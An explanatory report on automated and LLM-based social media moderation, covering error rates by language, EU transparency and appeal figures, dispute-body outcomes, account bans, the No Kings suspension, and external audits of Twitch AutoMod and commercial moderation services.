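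Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy by language, on a different platform, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They took tweets from one day in September 2022, including a random 30,000 in each of eight languages, and had three native speakers label each tweet. They scored the tweets with Perspective and widely used open classifiers, and Perspective did best in all eight languages.

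Their measure, average precision, tests how well a system ranks tweets from most to least suspicious. For each hateful tweet, it calculates what share of the tweets up to and including that one are hateful, then averages those shares. If the only three hateful tweets are in 1st, 4th and 10th place, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.60. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of all tweets that are hateful, so the last column here divides each score by that share.

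| Language | Tweets that were hateful | Average precision | Approximate multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 90 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 200 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 60 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |

The clearest failure is in Turkish, where the ranking was barely better than chance even though hate was more than twice as common as in English, which should have made a high score easier. Scores for Arabic are low on both measures, while Indonesian looks much better after allowing for how rare hate was. Scores for English are lower than for Spanish and Portuguese on both measures, so the amount of training text can't fully explain the differences. Each sample contained only 32 to 181 hateful tweets, so the smaller differences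 may be noise.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.1, an LLM from 2025, an English definition of hate speech and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each tweet. It achieved high recall but very low precision. The model received each tweet without replies or a full platform policy, so the result does not refute Meta's claims about newer systems with more context, but it does show that a leading model can accept all eight languages and still be unfit to remove posts in them on its own.

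Staffing mattered as well as detection. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the top of the list, using the numbers of moderators that X (formerly Twitter) reported in late 2023. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets would have gone almost unmoderated. Perspective ranked Spanish and Portuguese tweets comparatively well, but X had too few moderators to review them. Arabic had both weaker ranking and too few moderators. It would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German, for which roughly 1,000 were enough.

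Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent social media users, and 58 percent of the Tamil group said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42 percent of the Quechua group, 41 percent of the Maghrebi Arabic group and 22 percent of the Kiswahili group. These aren't error rates, since some of the removals were presumably correct. A low figure can also reflect missed violations. Some Quechua speakers said they chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated.

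### Error rates published in Europe

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Elsewhere, though, the paper lists LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country.

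The overall figures already show why comparing platforms is unsafe.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a nearly useless measure when violations are rare. If 0.3 percent of posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99.7 percent accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent even though, by the company's own count, its systems missed almost half of the violations.

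YouTube probably based its recall figure on something other than the roughly 30 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms. If its precision and recall figures both applied to those actions, there would have been about 17 billion violations in six months. X's recall of 99 percent is suspiciously high, because it implies that almost nothing got through. A platform can get a high recall by looking for misses only among posts its software has already flagged, and a lower one by searching more widely. Facebook's 52 percent may therefore come from a tougher test than X's 99 percent.

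Comparing languages within one platform is safer, provided that the platform sampled and labelled every language in the same way. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A Turkish post written in Berlin counts towards Germany, and wrongly removing it barely changes the German average. Snapchat said it used countries because it does not generally track the language of its content. The EU's official languages do not include Arabic, Turkish or Hebrew, so a platform can comply in full without publishing anything about them.

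Outsiders have had little chance to work out the figures themselves. The EU also runs a public database of individual moderation decisions, with a field for the content's language. *Automated Transparency* (2024) reports that Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com were the only very large platforms to fill it in, and none of them is a social network.

### Arabic and Hebrew

The best-known gap in moderation between two languages predates platforms' move to LLMs. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, described it at a June 2025 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025). She said Meta had classifiers to detect hate speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta removed legitimate posts by Arabic speakers and left up hate speech in Hebrew. She also cited a human rights review of Meta's moderation by the consultancy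 Business for Social Responsibility (BSR).

A platform that builds a classifier for one language but not another can cause wrongful removals in the first and misses in the second. A classifier that scans every Arabic post will find violations but also remove some innocent posts. If Hebrew has no classifier, Hebrew posts will come down mainly when somebody reports them, so fewer will be wrongly removed and more violations will be missed. Removal totals would then make Arabic speakers appear to break the rules more often, even if they don't.

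Fatafta said that removals of terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77 percent of the time. If she meant the share of removals, precision was 23 percent, but the figure is second-hand and we can't tell from it which posts were counted. Moderation systems also labelled Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, whose name an armed group also uses, as a terrorist organisation. In another case, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian construction worker's harmless post into a threat, which led to his wrongful detention.

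Heavy enforcement in a language may not target its worst content. Within five months of the day that Tonneau and colleagues sampled, Twitter had suspended 27 percent of the accounts in the Arabic sample and 11 percent of those in the English sample. Among accounts that had posted hate, it had suspended 12 percent in each language. Many of the suspended accounts were probably spammers, so the gap doesn't prove bias against Arabic speakers, but Twitter's extra suspensions in Arabic clearly did little about hate.

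Since then, Maghrebi users have told Elswah and colleagues that platforms often restricted their posts about the war in Gaza, and Meta's staff have complained of wrongful removals outside English. An LLM that reads both Arabic and Hebrew could in principle make up for the missing Hebrew classifier, but it could still judge posts in one language more harshly than posts in the other. Neither Meta's global precision figure nor the DSA figures can show whether it does. To find out, Meta would have to apply the same rule to samples of removed and remaining posts in both languages and have native speakers check the verdicts.

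### Explanations written by the people concerned

A platform could ask a community to write down the local knowledge a model lacks. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mod-Guide*, working in Bangladesh with Hindus, the largest religious minority, and Chakma people, the largest Indigenous ethnic minority. Over a month in late 2024, 11 people from each group collected posts they found insensitive but the majority tended to see as harmless. They explained what was wrong with each post, drawing on scripture, rights documents and their own experience. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about Chakma people, all put into Bengali.

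The researchers asked GPT-4 to comment on posts from this collection, first without help and then with software that searched the collection and gave the model the most relevant passages. They also had it play five roles, including a teacher, a judge and a protector of minorities. The model tended to answer in English even when the question was in Bengali, so they had to add an instruction to translate.

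An Indigenous expert and a Hindu expert compared GPT-4's answers about ten posts, with and without explanations from their communities. One post told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most Chakma people live, that they didn't know how little they knew. Without the explanations, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in the post. With them, it called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. The Indigenous expert thought the second answer was more accurate. The Hindu expert found GPT-4's unaided answers mostly correct but shallow.

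The explanations did not fix every error. One post contained a term for ethnic minorities that many of them find offensive. It also contained a vulgar Bengali abbreviation, typed in Latin letters and aimed at Indigenous women. The model detected the offensive term but missed the abbreviation, with or without an explanation. In another post, a man mocked people who were guarding Hindu idols and offered to come if any needed breaking. Responding as a mediator, the tool objected to the disrespect and recommended mutual understanding, but didn't mention the offer to break idols. To enforce a rule on threats, a platform would need the model to detect such an offer.

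Fifteen people from majority and minority groups then picked the most useful of the five roles' answers. Their choices differed by ethnicity but not detectably by religion, though a study of fifteen people could easily miss a religious difference.

The design also favours the tool. The test posts came from the same collection that the software searched, so GPT-4 may have received the explanation written for the very post it was judging. A fairer test would use posts left out of that collection. Somebody had found every example insensitive, so the study can't measure how often the tool would flag harmless posts. It tested only written feedback in Bengali and didn't cover removals or the Chakma language, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Das and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and warn that members of the same community can disagree. Their method is still promising because a community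 can add or correct an explanation without retraining the model, and a reviewer can see which explanation the model used.

### When a crisis outruns the tests

A war or uprising can change what words mean within days. People invent names for armed groups, insults for the other side, and code to avoid moderation, such as the watermelon emoji for Palestine. David Sullivan of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry body, told the same panel that models perform poorly on new problems their training data does not adequately represent.

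Policy-as-prompt helps with part of this, because a platform can add a definition the same day. But if a hurried definition described the watermelon emoji as a sign of support for violence, the model might remove peaceful posts by people who adopted the emoji because their earlier posts kept disappearing.

A platform can check quickly for that kind of mistake. Suppose three people who know the dialect each read the same 400 posts that the model removed because of the new term. At 100 posts an hour, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues assume, each person finishes in four hours. If 80 percent of the removals were correct, the estimate of that share would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

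Finding the misses takes far longer. Only about 0.25 percent of the Arabic tweets in the 2022 sample were hateful. At that rate, three people would each have to read about 40,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones, which would take 1,200 hours in total. Searching for known terms is much faster, but it can't find terms the platform doesn't know, and weighted sampling helps little if the classifier doesn't detect them. Local speakers would hear those terms first, but Elswah and colleagues found that language researchers in these regions often felt that technology companies ignored them.

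Platforms under pressure have taken a cruder approach. According to Fatafta, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed before acting on Arabic content from 85 percent to 25 percent during crises. The cost calculation for thresholds shows how large that change is. If a platform sets its threshold t to minimise expected cost, then

C_wrong / C_miss = t / (1 − t)

At a removal threshold of 0.85, a wrongful removal counts as 5.7 times as bad as a miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes it count as a third as bad, a 17-fold drop. A post that scores 0.30 now comes down even though, if the scores are accurate, it has a 70 percent chance of having broken no rule.

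Two arguments support lowering the threshold during a war. Incitement can get people killed, so a miss does more harm, and if violations become more common, scores calibrated in peacetime will be too low. But wrongful removals also do more harm in a war, when people use their accounts to find safety and document abuses, as Fatafta pointed out. Neither argument justifies lowering the threshold for only one side's language, unless the platform has evidence that the danger is greater in that language.

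A platform could use the lower threshold only to limit a post's spread for a few hours, and keep the higher one for deleting it. Someone who reads the dialect would then have to review the post within that time.

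## Account penalties and appeals

Limiting a post's spread is among the mildest penalties a platform can impose. It can also delete the post, bar the author from some features or close the account. If a model misreads the campaigner's post as a threat, she could lose some readers for a day, or every photograph and contact she has on Facebook.

The mildest penalty, showing a post to fewer people, is often the hardest to contest because users may not know about it. A campaigner can see when her post has been removed, but if the platform leaves it up and limits its reach, she may conclude that nobody was interested.

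### From a strike to a closed account

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways Meta closes accounts. In the first, which applies to most violations, Meta removes the post and may record a strike against the account. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Later strikes bring restrictions, and Meta disables the account when it reaches a set number of strikes. Strikes expire after a year.

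Facebook can suspend an account for increasingly long periods before closing it, but Instagram has no such middle step. Meta told the Board that it only stops offending Instagram accounts from broadcasting live, which already requires more than 1,000 followers. Someone with a small Instagram account could therefore go from warnings to a permanent ban without first receiving a penalty that affects them. The Board also found that one Meta page listed a 30-day posting ban as starting at five strikes, while another listed it at ten.

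Strikes can turn a small difference in error rates into a large difference in who loses an account. Suppose a platform disables any account that gets five strikes in a year, and a woman and a man each write 3,000 harmless posts and comments that year. The system wrongly removes 0.1 percent of hers, so she can expect three strikes. It misreads his dialect and removes 0.2 percent of his, so he can expect six. If the errors are independent and neither of them appeals, her chance of losing the account is about 18 percent and his is about 71 percent. A working appeal process would cancel most of those strikes before they added up.

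Meta can disable an account after a single post if it considers the violation egregious, an approach the Board calls "one and done". Such violations include child sexual exploitation, dealing in dangerous drugs and posts that create a genuine risk of physical harm. The campaigner could therefore lose her account immediately if her boast were judged a serious threat.

Even a tiny error rate matters under such a rule. If a system falsely detected child abuse material in one of every ten million harmless uploads, a platform with a billion uploads a day would wrongly accuse about 100 people daily. The Board received more than 750 valid public comments on its case, many from people who said they had never posted anything like child exploitation material but Meta had banned them for it. The Board acknowledges that these accounts are anecdotal.

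### Appealing to the platform

A user who loses a post or an account may have several places to appeal, depending on the platform and where she lives.

| Route | Who or what decides | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own appeal | A model, a reviewer or both | Yes, it is the platform's decision |
| An out-of-court dispute body (EU only) | The body's own reviewers | No |
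| The Oversight Board (Meta only) | Board members | Yes, on individual posts |
| A court | Judges | Yes |

Meta's March 2026 plan left "the final decision on appeals of account disablement" to people. In July, however, the New York Times reported that users whose accounts AI had mistakenly deleted still had to rely on AI to resolve the problem (republished in The Star as *What happened when Meta used AI to ban accounts*, 2026).

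*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English online from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected her appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

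*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells the case of Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost her accounts in September, including a 20-year-old Facebook profile. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed the case and that she couldn't appeal again. Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", and she could reach only the company's chatbots.

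Meta's spokesman repeated to the Times that its newer tools do better than human staff on average, and added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may mean the newer models didn't make those five bans, but it doesn't explain who or what rejected the appeals.

Meta's promise and what users describe could both be true if few appeals reach the "final decision". Software might reject most appeals, with a person deciding only the cases that go further. A person may also have made some of the quick rejections, since a hurried reviewer can dismiss a case in a minute. Meta could settle the question by publishing the share of account appeals that people decide and how long they spend on each.

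Some users got their accounts back by attracting press or public attention. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened. EFF reports that Women Help Women, which shares information about abortion, recovered its Instagram account only after a public campaign and national news coverage. These cases show that Meta had enough evidence to restore some accounts but didn't act on it until outsiders asked. They don't show how often appeals work, because journalists and campaigners mostly hear from people whose appeals failed.

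A better content model might not have helped Rodney, because if the hackers posted the material, a model could have judged it correctly and Meta would still have punished the wrong person. Giving an automated assistant more power to restore accounts is also risky, because account thieves will ask it for help too. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin.

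### What users in the EU can demand

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account must normally give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied and why, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. "Doesn't follow our rules" would fall far short of this, but Ault, in Canada, and the campaigner, in her English town, are both outside the EU.

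Article 20 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to run a free complaint system that stays open for at least six months after a decision. People can use it to challenge removals, bans and decisions to leave reported content up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform must not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

A model may therefore sort complaints and draft replies. But if software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, that would be hard to reconcile with the article, since she was running her business from an EU country. The wording still leaves a gap, because an employee who approves 1,000 of a model's recommendations in an hour has taken part in every decision without reviewing any of them.

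Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage in good faith and pay the body's fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to comply with the decision. Users can still go to court. So when Meta told Hanson that she could not request another review, that can only have been true of Meta's own process.

Platforms handle most appeals themselves. In two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through internal systems, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

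ECNL argues that LLMs can sort appeals but shouldn't decide them, because an automated appeal against an automated decision risks becoming a loop. The Commission's figures come to about 226,000 appeals a day. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each, the platforms would together need roughly 2,350 eight-hour shifts a day, before allowing for the uneven spread of languages. That is expensive, but companies this large could afford it.

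### What the dispute bodies have found

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content. Its staff then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, and they take human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule in the user's favour by default.

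The Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results for the decisions the Centre had made by the end of March.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

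Users won 88 percent of these decisions, mostly by default because platforms failed to send the content. In the cases the Centre reviewed, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions. Defaults also raised the users' success rate in the Centre's first report. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, users had won more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions, and about two-thirds of those wins were by default. This implies that the Centre overturned the platform's decision in roughly half of the cases it examined.

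The latest overturn rate also varies with the type of dispute. The Centre overturned 52 percent of nearly 600 removals and 63 percent of more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up. For suspended accounts the rate was 35 percent, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. Sometimes they said they couldn't find it, and sometimes they sent only the user's profile description. The 35 percent is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of suspensions that nobody outside the platforms could examine. A user who wins by default gets a non-binding decision that isn't based on her posts.

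The Centre does not take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which excludes some of the people with the most to lose. It couldn't have helped Rodney even if she had lived in Europe. Cases take 65 days on average, which is slow for anything tied to a date. A Czech photographer who disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 had the picture restored in March. A candidate whose post was removed in the week of an election would probably wait until about two months after the vote for a decision.

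Other bodies report similar results. Stieffatre, writing for Agence Europe, puts their combined overturn rate at 52 percent in the first half of 2025, based on more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of removals that were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal and those who were wronged are more likely to do so. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10 percent of them wrongly, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. If users appeal 1 percent of the 90,000 correct removals, those 900 appeals fail. More than half of all appeals will then succeed if users appeal more than 900 of the 10,000 wrongful removals.

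| Wronged users who appeal | Appeals that should succeed | Appeals that should fail | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| 2% | 200 | 900 | 18% |

The overturn rate falls by half while the platform's accuracy stays exactly the same. In general, if e is the share of removals that are wrong, and a_wrong and a_right are the shares of wrongly and rightly removed users who appeal, then

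overturn rate = e × a_wrong / (e × a_wrong + (1 − e) × a_right)

The overturn rate can also stay nearly flat while moderation gets worse. If wrongful removals doubled to 20,000 while the share of wronged users who appealed fell to 2.2 percent, 440 of 1,240 appeals would succeed, an overturn rate of 35 percent, almost the same as before. A platform could unintentionally cause such a drop in appeals by adding a chatbot that wears people down or a notice that makes an appeal look hopeless.

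The number of overturned decisions sets a minimum for the number of wrongful ones. In the first row of the table, reviewers found 500 wrongful removals, so there were at least 500. The Commission's figure likewise suggests that platforms in the EU made about 50 million wrongful decisions in two years, though they may have reversed some correct decisions out of leniency.

The 30 percent and 59 percent rates can't be compared directly either. Only persistent users take a case to an outside body, and the Centre can review only the content it gets to see. If platforms are more likely to produce the content in cases they expect to win, the Centre's overturn rate is too low. If people and organisations bring mainly strong cases, the rate is higher than it would be for ordinary appeals.

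Appeals reveal even fewer misses, because the author of a threat that stays up has no reason to complain. Suppose users report 200 of the 2,000 misses on the invented platform from the discussion of error counts, the platform leaves 150 of those up, and 2 percent of the people who reported them appeal. Three of the 2,000 misses would then reach an appeal. Threats in a private group of people who agree with one another might produce no reports.

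People challenge some decisions to leave content up. The Centre reviewed 1,433 reported posts that platforms had left up under their hate speech rules and disagreed with the platform on 1,006. This is strong evidence that platforms mishandle many reports of hate speech, but it doesn't show how much unreported hate speech they miss.

In the Board's account case, a man with more than 70,000 Instagram followers posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta missed the posts and reviewed them only after she had complained to employees she knew, and only on her second attempt. It then banned the account permanently. The Board agreed with the ban but pointed out that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse.

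### The Oversight Board and the courts

Under its charter, the Board can hear users' appeals about individual posts on Meta's platforms but not about lost accounts. It heard the journalist's case only because Meta referred it, as a pilot for a wider role. The Board made no formal recommendations to Meta but set out principles for the industry. Under these principles, platforms should let users explain in writing why a decision was wrong, give them specific reasons and prioritise human review in borderline cases. The Board added that sending a decision back through the same automated process with the same inputs is not an effective appeal.

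Courts can force a platform to act, sometimes quickly. On 10 October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting him and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Five days later, and ten days before the vote, the court ordered Meta to treat the two equally. It threatened a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The daily fine would be less than 0.02 percent of Meta's average daily revenue in 2025.

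Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. Its filing listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. So Meta can provide fast human review under court scrutiny, although few users could bring a case like Lula's. Lula won the election, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

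Prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. The difference does weaken it, but a technical fault can affect one campaign more by accident, for instance if that campaign relies more on the broken feature. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. In a statement on 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta had over-enforced its fraud rules against Lula's advertising accounts and should have referred the problem to an internal team of expert reviewers.

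### The "No Kings" suspension

The Board's statement also dealt with a suspension in the United States. On Saturday 17 October, the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, was holding nearly 3,000 events to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The account was back about 90 minutes later, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

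Just after 6 p.m., Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the suspension an error and apologised. He said that accounts that post, share or comment very often can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

The next day Stone gave a different explanation. He said Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate. He didn't say which tool it was or who was running it, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

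On either explanation, Meta's software reacted to the pace of the account's activity, not to anything the coalition had written, so the case is not evidence that an LLM misjudged a post. It does show that automated enforcement wrongly suspended the account on the afternoon when the coalition needed it most. Meta said an automated review found the mistake after about an hour, much faster than most appeals, but the coalition did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m., four hours after the suspension.

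The Oversight Board said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It also asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta designate important civic groups so that a person reviews a decision before it takes effect.

Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, and reports that Meta did not answer when asked whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. The question is fair, but a list of errors affecting Trump's critics can't show bias without a comparable count for his supporters.

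The coalition rebutted Meta's first explanation by counting its own posts, though the count was irrelevant if Meta's second explanation was true. It had journalists who could keep questioning Meta, but a user with only one appeal would have used it to answer the wrong accusation.

### Reasons written by a model

A good explanation of a decision helps the user see which fact to dispute. If a campaigner learned that the model had taken "on Thursday" as the date of an attack, she could reply that Thursday was polling day. ECNL suggests that LLMs could also point to the moments in an hour-long video that may break a rule, which human moderators rarely have time to do. The user could then edit those moments or write a better appeal.

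ECNL also raises the risk that such a reason misrepresents the decision. This risk is greatest when one system makes the decision and another explains it. If a classifier removes a post and an LLM writes the notice afterwards, the reason in the notice can only be a guess.

A platform can check whether a model's stated reason affected its verdict by changing the fact the reason cites. For example, it could give the model the campaigner's post again without "on Thursday". If the verdict is still "threat", the date did not decide it. One such result doesn't prove that the model invented the reason, since two facts may each have been enough for a removal. But repeating the check over several hundred removals would show the platform how often the reasons it gives people affect the verdict.

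No one has tested whether model-written reasons help users win appeals, either. ECNL argues for them without experimental evidence. A platform could give half of its users a model-written reason and the other half only the name of the rule, then have experts check a sample of removals from both groups. Helpful reasons would increase appeals mainly among users whose content was wrongly removed. Persuasive but false reasons could convince those users not to appeal. In the table above, that would cut the overturn rate from 36 to 18 percent, which the platform might mistake for progress.

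### Whether a second model is a second opinion

A platform might assign appeals to a different model from the one that made the original decision. The benefit depends on how correlated the two models' errors are, as it does when two platforms judge the same post. Suppose each model wrongly removes 1 percent of innocent posts. If their errors are independent, the second model repeats only 1 percent of the first one's wrongful removals. If the correlation is 0.5, it repeats about half. It would then reject about 250 of the 500 justified appeals in the earlier example, and the overturn rate would be 18 percent even if it made no other mistakes. The platform could not tell from that rate whether wronged users had stopped appealing or the second model had wrongly rejected half of their appeals.

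New information can matter more than a new model. If neither model has information about the election, both may classify the campaigner's post as a threat, but the original model might reverse its decision if given her explanation. The National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC, 2026) asked the Board for both a chance for users to present additional information and review by people who took no part in the first decision. The platform would still have to check users' explanations, because someone who made a real threat could also claim that Thursday is polling day.

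A human reviewer who sees the model's verdict and a fluent justification may simply agree, especially when the queue is long, so human review isn't automatically independent. To measure this, a platform could add removals that experts know to be wrong to the appeals queue, then compare how many are restored by a second model, a person working alone and a person shown the model's reasoning. If people caught far fewer errors after reading the model's reasoning, the platform would do better to hide it until they had reached their own verdict.

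## Tests run from outside the platform

Anyone with an account can publish test posts and record which ones stay up, though only the platform can plant known mistakes in its own appeals queue. Without the platform's help, researchers can also query a moderation service that a company sells to developers, for example to compare its scores for two sentences that differ only in the group they name. They can also collect public posts and look for misses.

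These methods test different parts of a system. Test posts show what the platform does, but only to the researchers' own accounts. Queries to a commercial service show its scores but not how a platform uses them. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs and Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of seven systems both queried models directly. A collection of public posts contains only what the platform left up, so it can reveal misses but not wrongful removals.

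### Test messages on Twitch

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the tool that the live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers to filter their chat. They surveyed 43 large platforms and chose Twitch because its moderation software was more than a list of banned words and because they could post hate speech in a private stream, where strangers wouldn't see it. Twitch also let them adjust each filter and see AutoMod's reason for blocking a message.

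The researchers ran three bots on private Twitch streams. One sent the messages, another recorded what appeared in the chat, and the third recorded what AutoMod held back. Some messages reached neither of the recording bots. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch uses a word list to block such messages before they reach AutoMod.

In December 2024 and January 2025, the bots sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four research collections. These were the results with the discrimination filters at their strictest.

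| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written by people to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate, written by GPT-3) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (from Twitter) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78 percent of the hateful messages overall and 94 percent in the collection where it did worst. On DynaHate it blocked 41 percent of both hateful and harmless messages, which is no better than blocking messages at random at that rate.

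Slurs explain much of this. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that had got through without a slur and replaced the name of the targeted group with one. Twitch then blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write educational or supportive messages around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. One message began "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod blocked 98.5 percent of these messages at its strictest setting and 89.5 percent two levels lower, although Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. The researchers chose the phrases because they were sensitive, so these rates don't apply to harmless chat in general.

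Disguising a word often got it through. Putting a space inside the word cut the share blocked from 100 percent to 22 percent, and using asterisks cut it to 4 percent. The n-word got through only when it was spelled backwards.

The apparent word list also protects groups unequally. With the filter for race and religion switched off, the list accounted for 37 percent of the anti-Black hate that Twitch still caught in two of the collections, compared with 6 percent for hate against Jews and 9 percent for hate against Muslims.

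It is only partly known what technology Twitch uses.

| Part of Twitch's chat moderation | Technology | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMod's category filters | Machine learning, of an unspecified type | Twitch's documentation |
| A streamer's own blocklist | A word list | Twitch's documentation |
| Blocking before AutoMod | Probably a word list | The researchers' inference from what vanished |
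| The filter viewers can switch on | Unknown, but it behaves like AutoMod at its strictest | A check of 200 messages |
| Smart Detection, then in beta | A model that learns from moderators' decisions | Twitch's documentation (not tested) |

The audit does not identify any of these parts as an LLM, and AutoMod seems to behave much more like an older classifier. The results are therefore poor evidence about LLM moderation. They better support the conclusion that a large platform can run a weak filter for years without publishing how poorly it performs.

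For comparison, Shukla and colleagues gave seven open LLMs, the newest from early 2025, Twitch's guidelines and a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72 and 86 percent of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24 percent. The published scores imply that at least one of the models wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless messages, not much more than AutoMod did. The comparison did not measure speed, which matters because live chat needs a verdict almost instantly.

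### Queries to commercial services

Companies that sell moderation to developers will score any text for anyone who pays, so researchers can test these services on a much larger scale. *Lost in Moderation* reports more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective. These are the error rates on two of the paper's four collections, a set of comments on news sites and SBIC, where much of the hate is implied.

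| Service | News comments: harmless text flagged | News comments: hate missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless text in both collections. Every service missed more of the hate speech in SBIC than in the other collection, and OpenAI's service and Perspective each missed over half of the hate speech in SBIC. Amazon's and OpenAI's services were the most consistent across all four collections.

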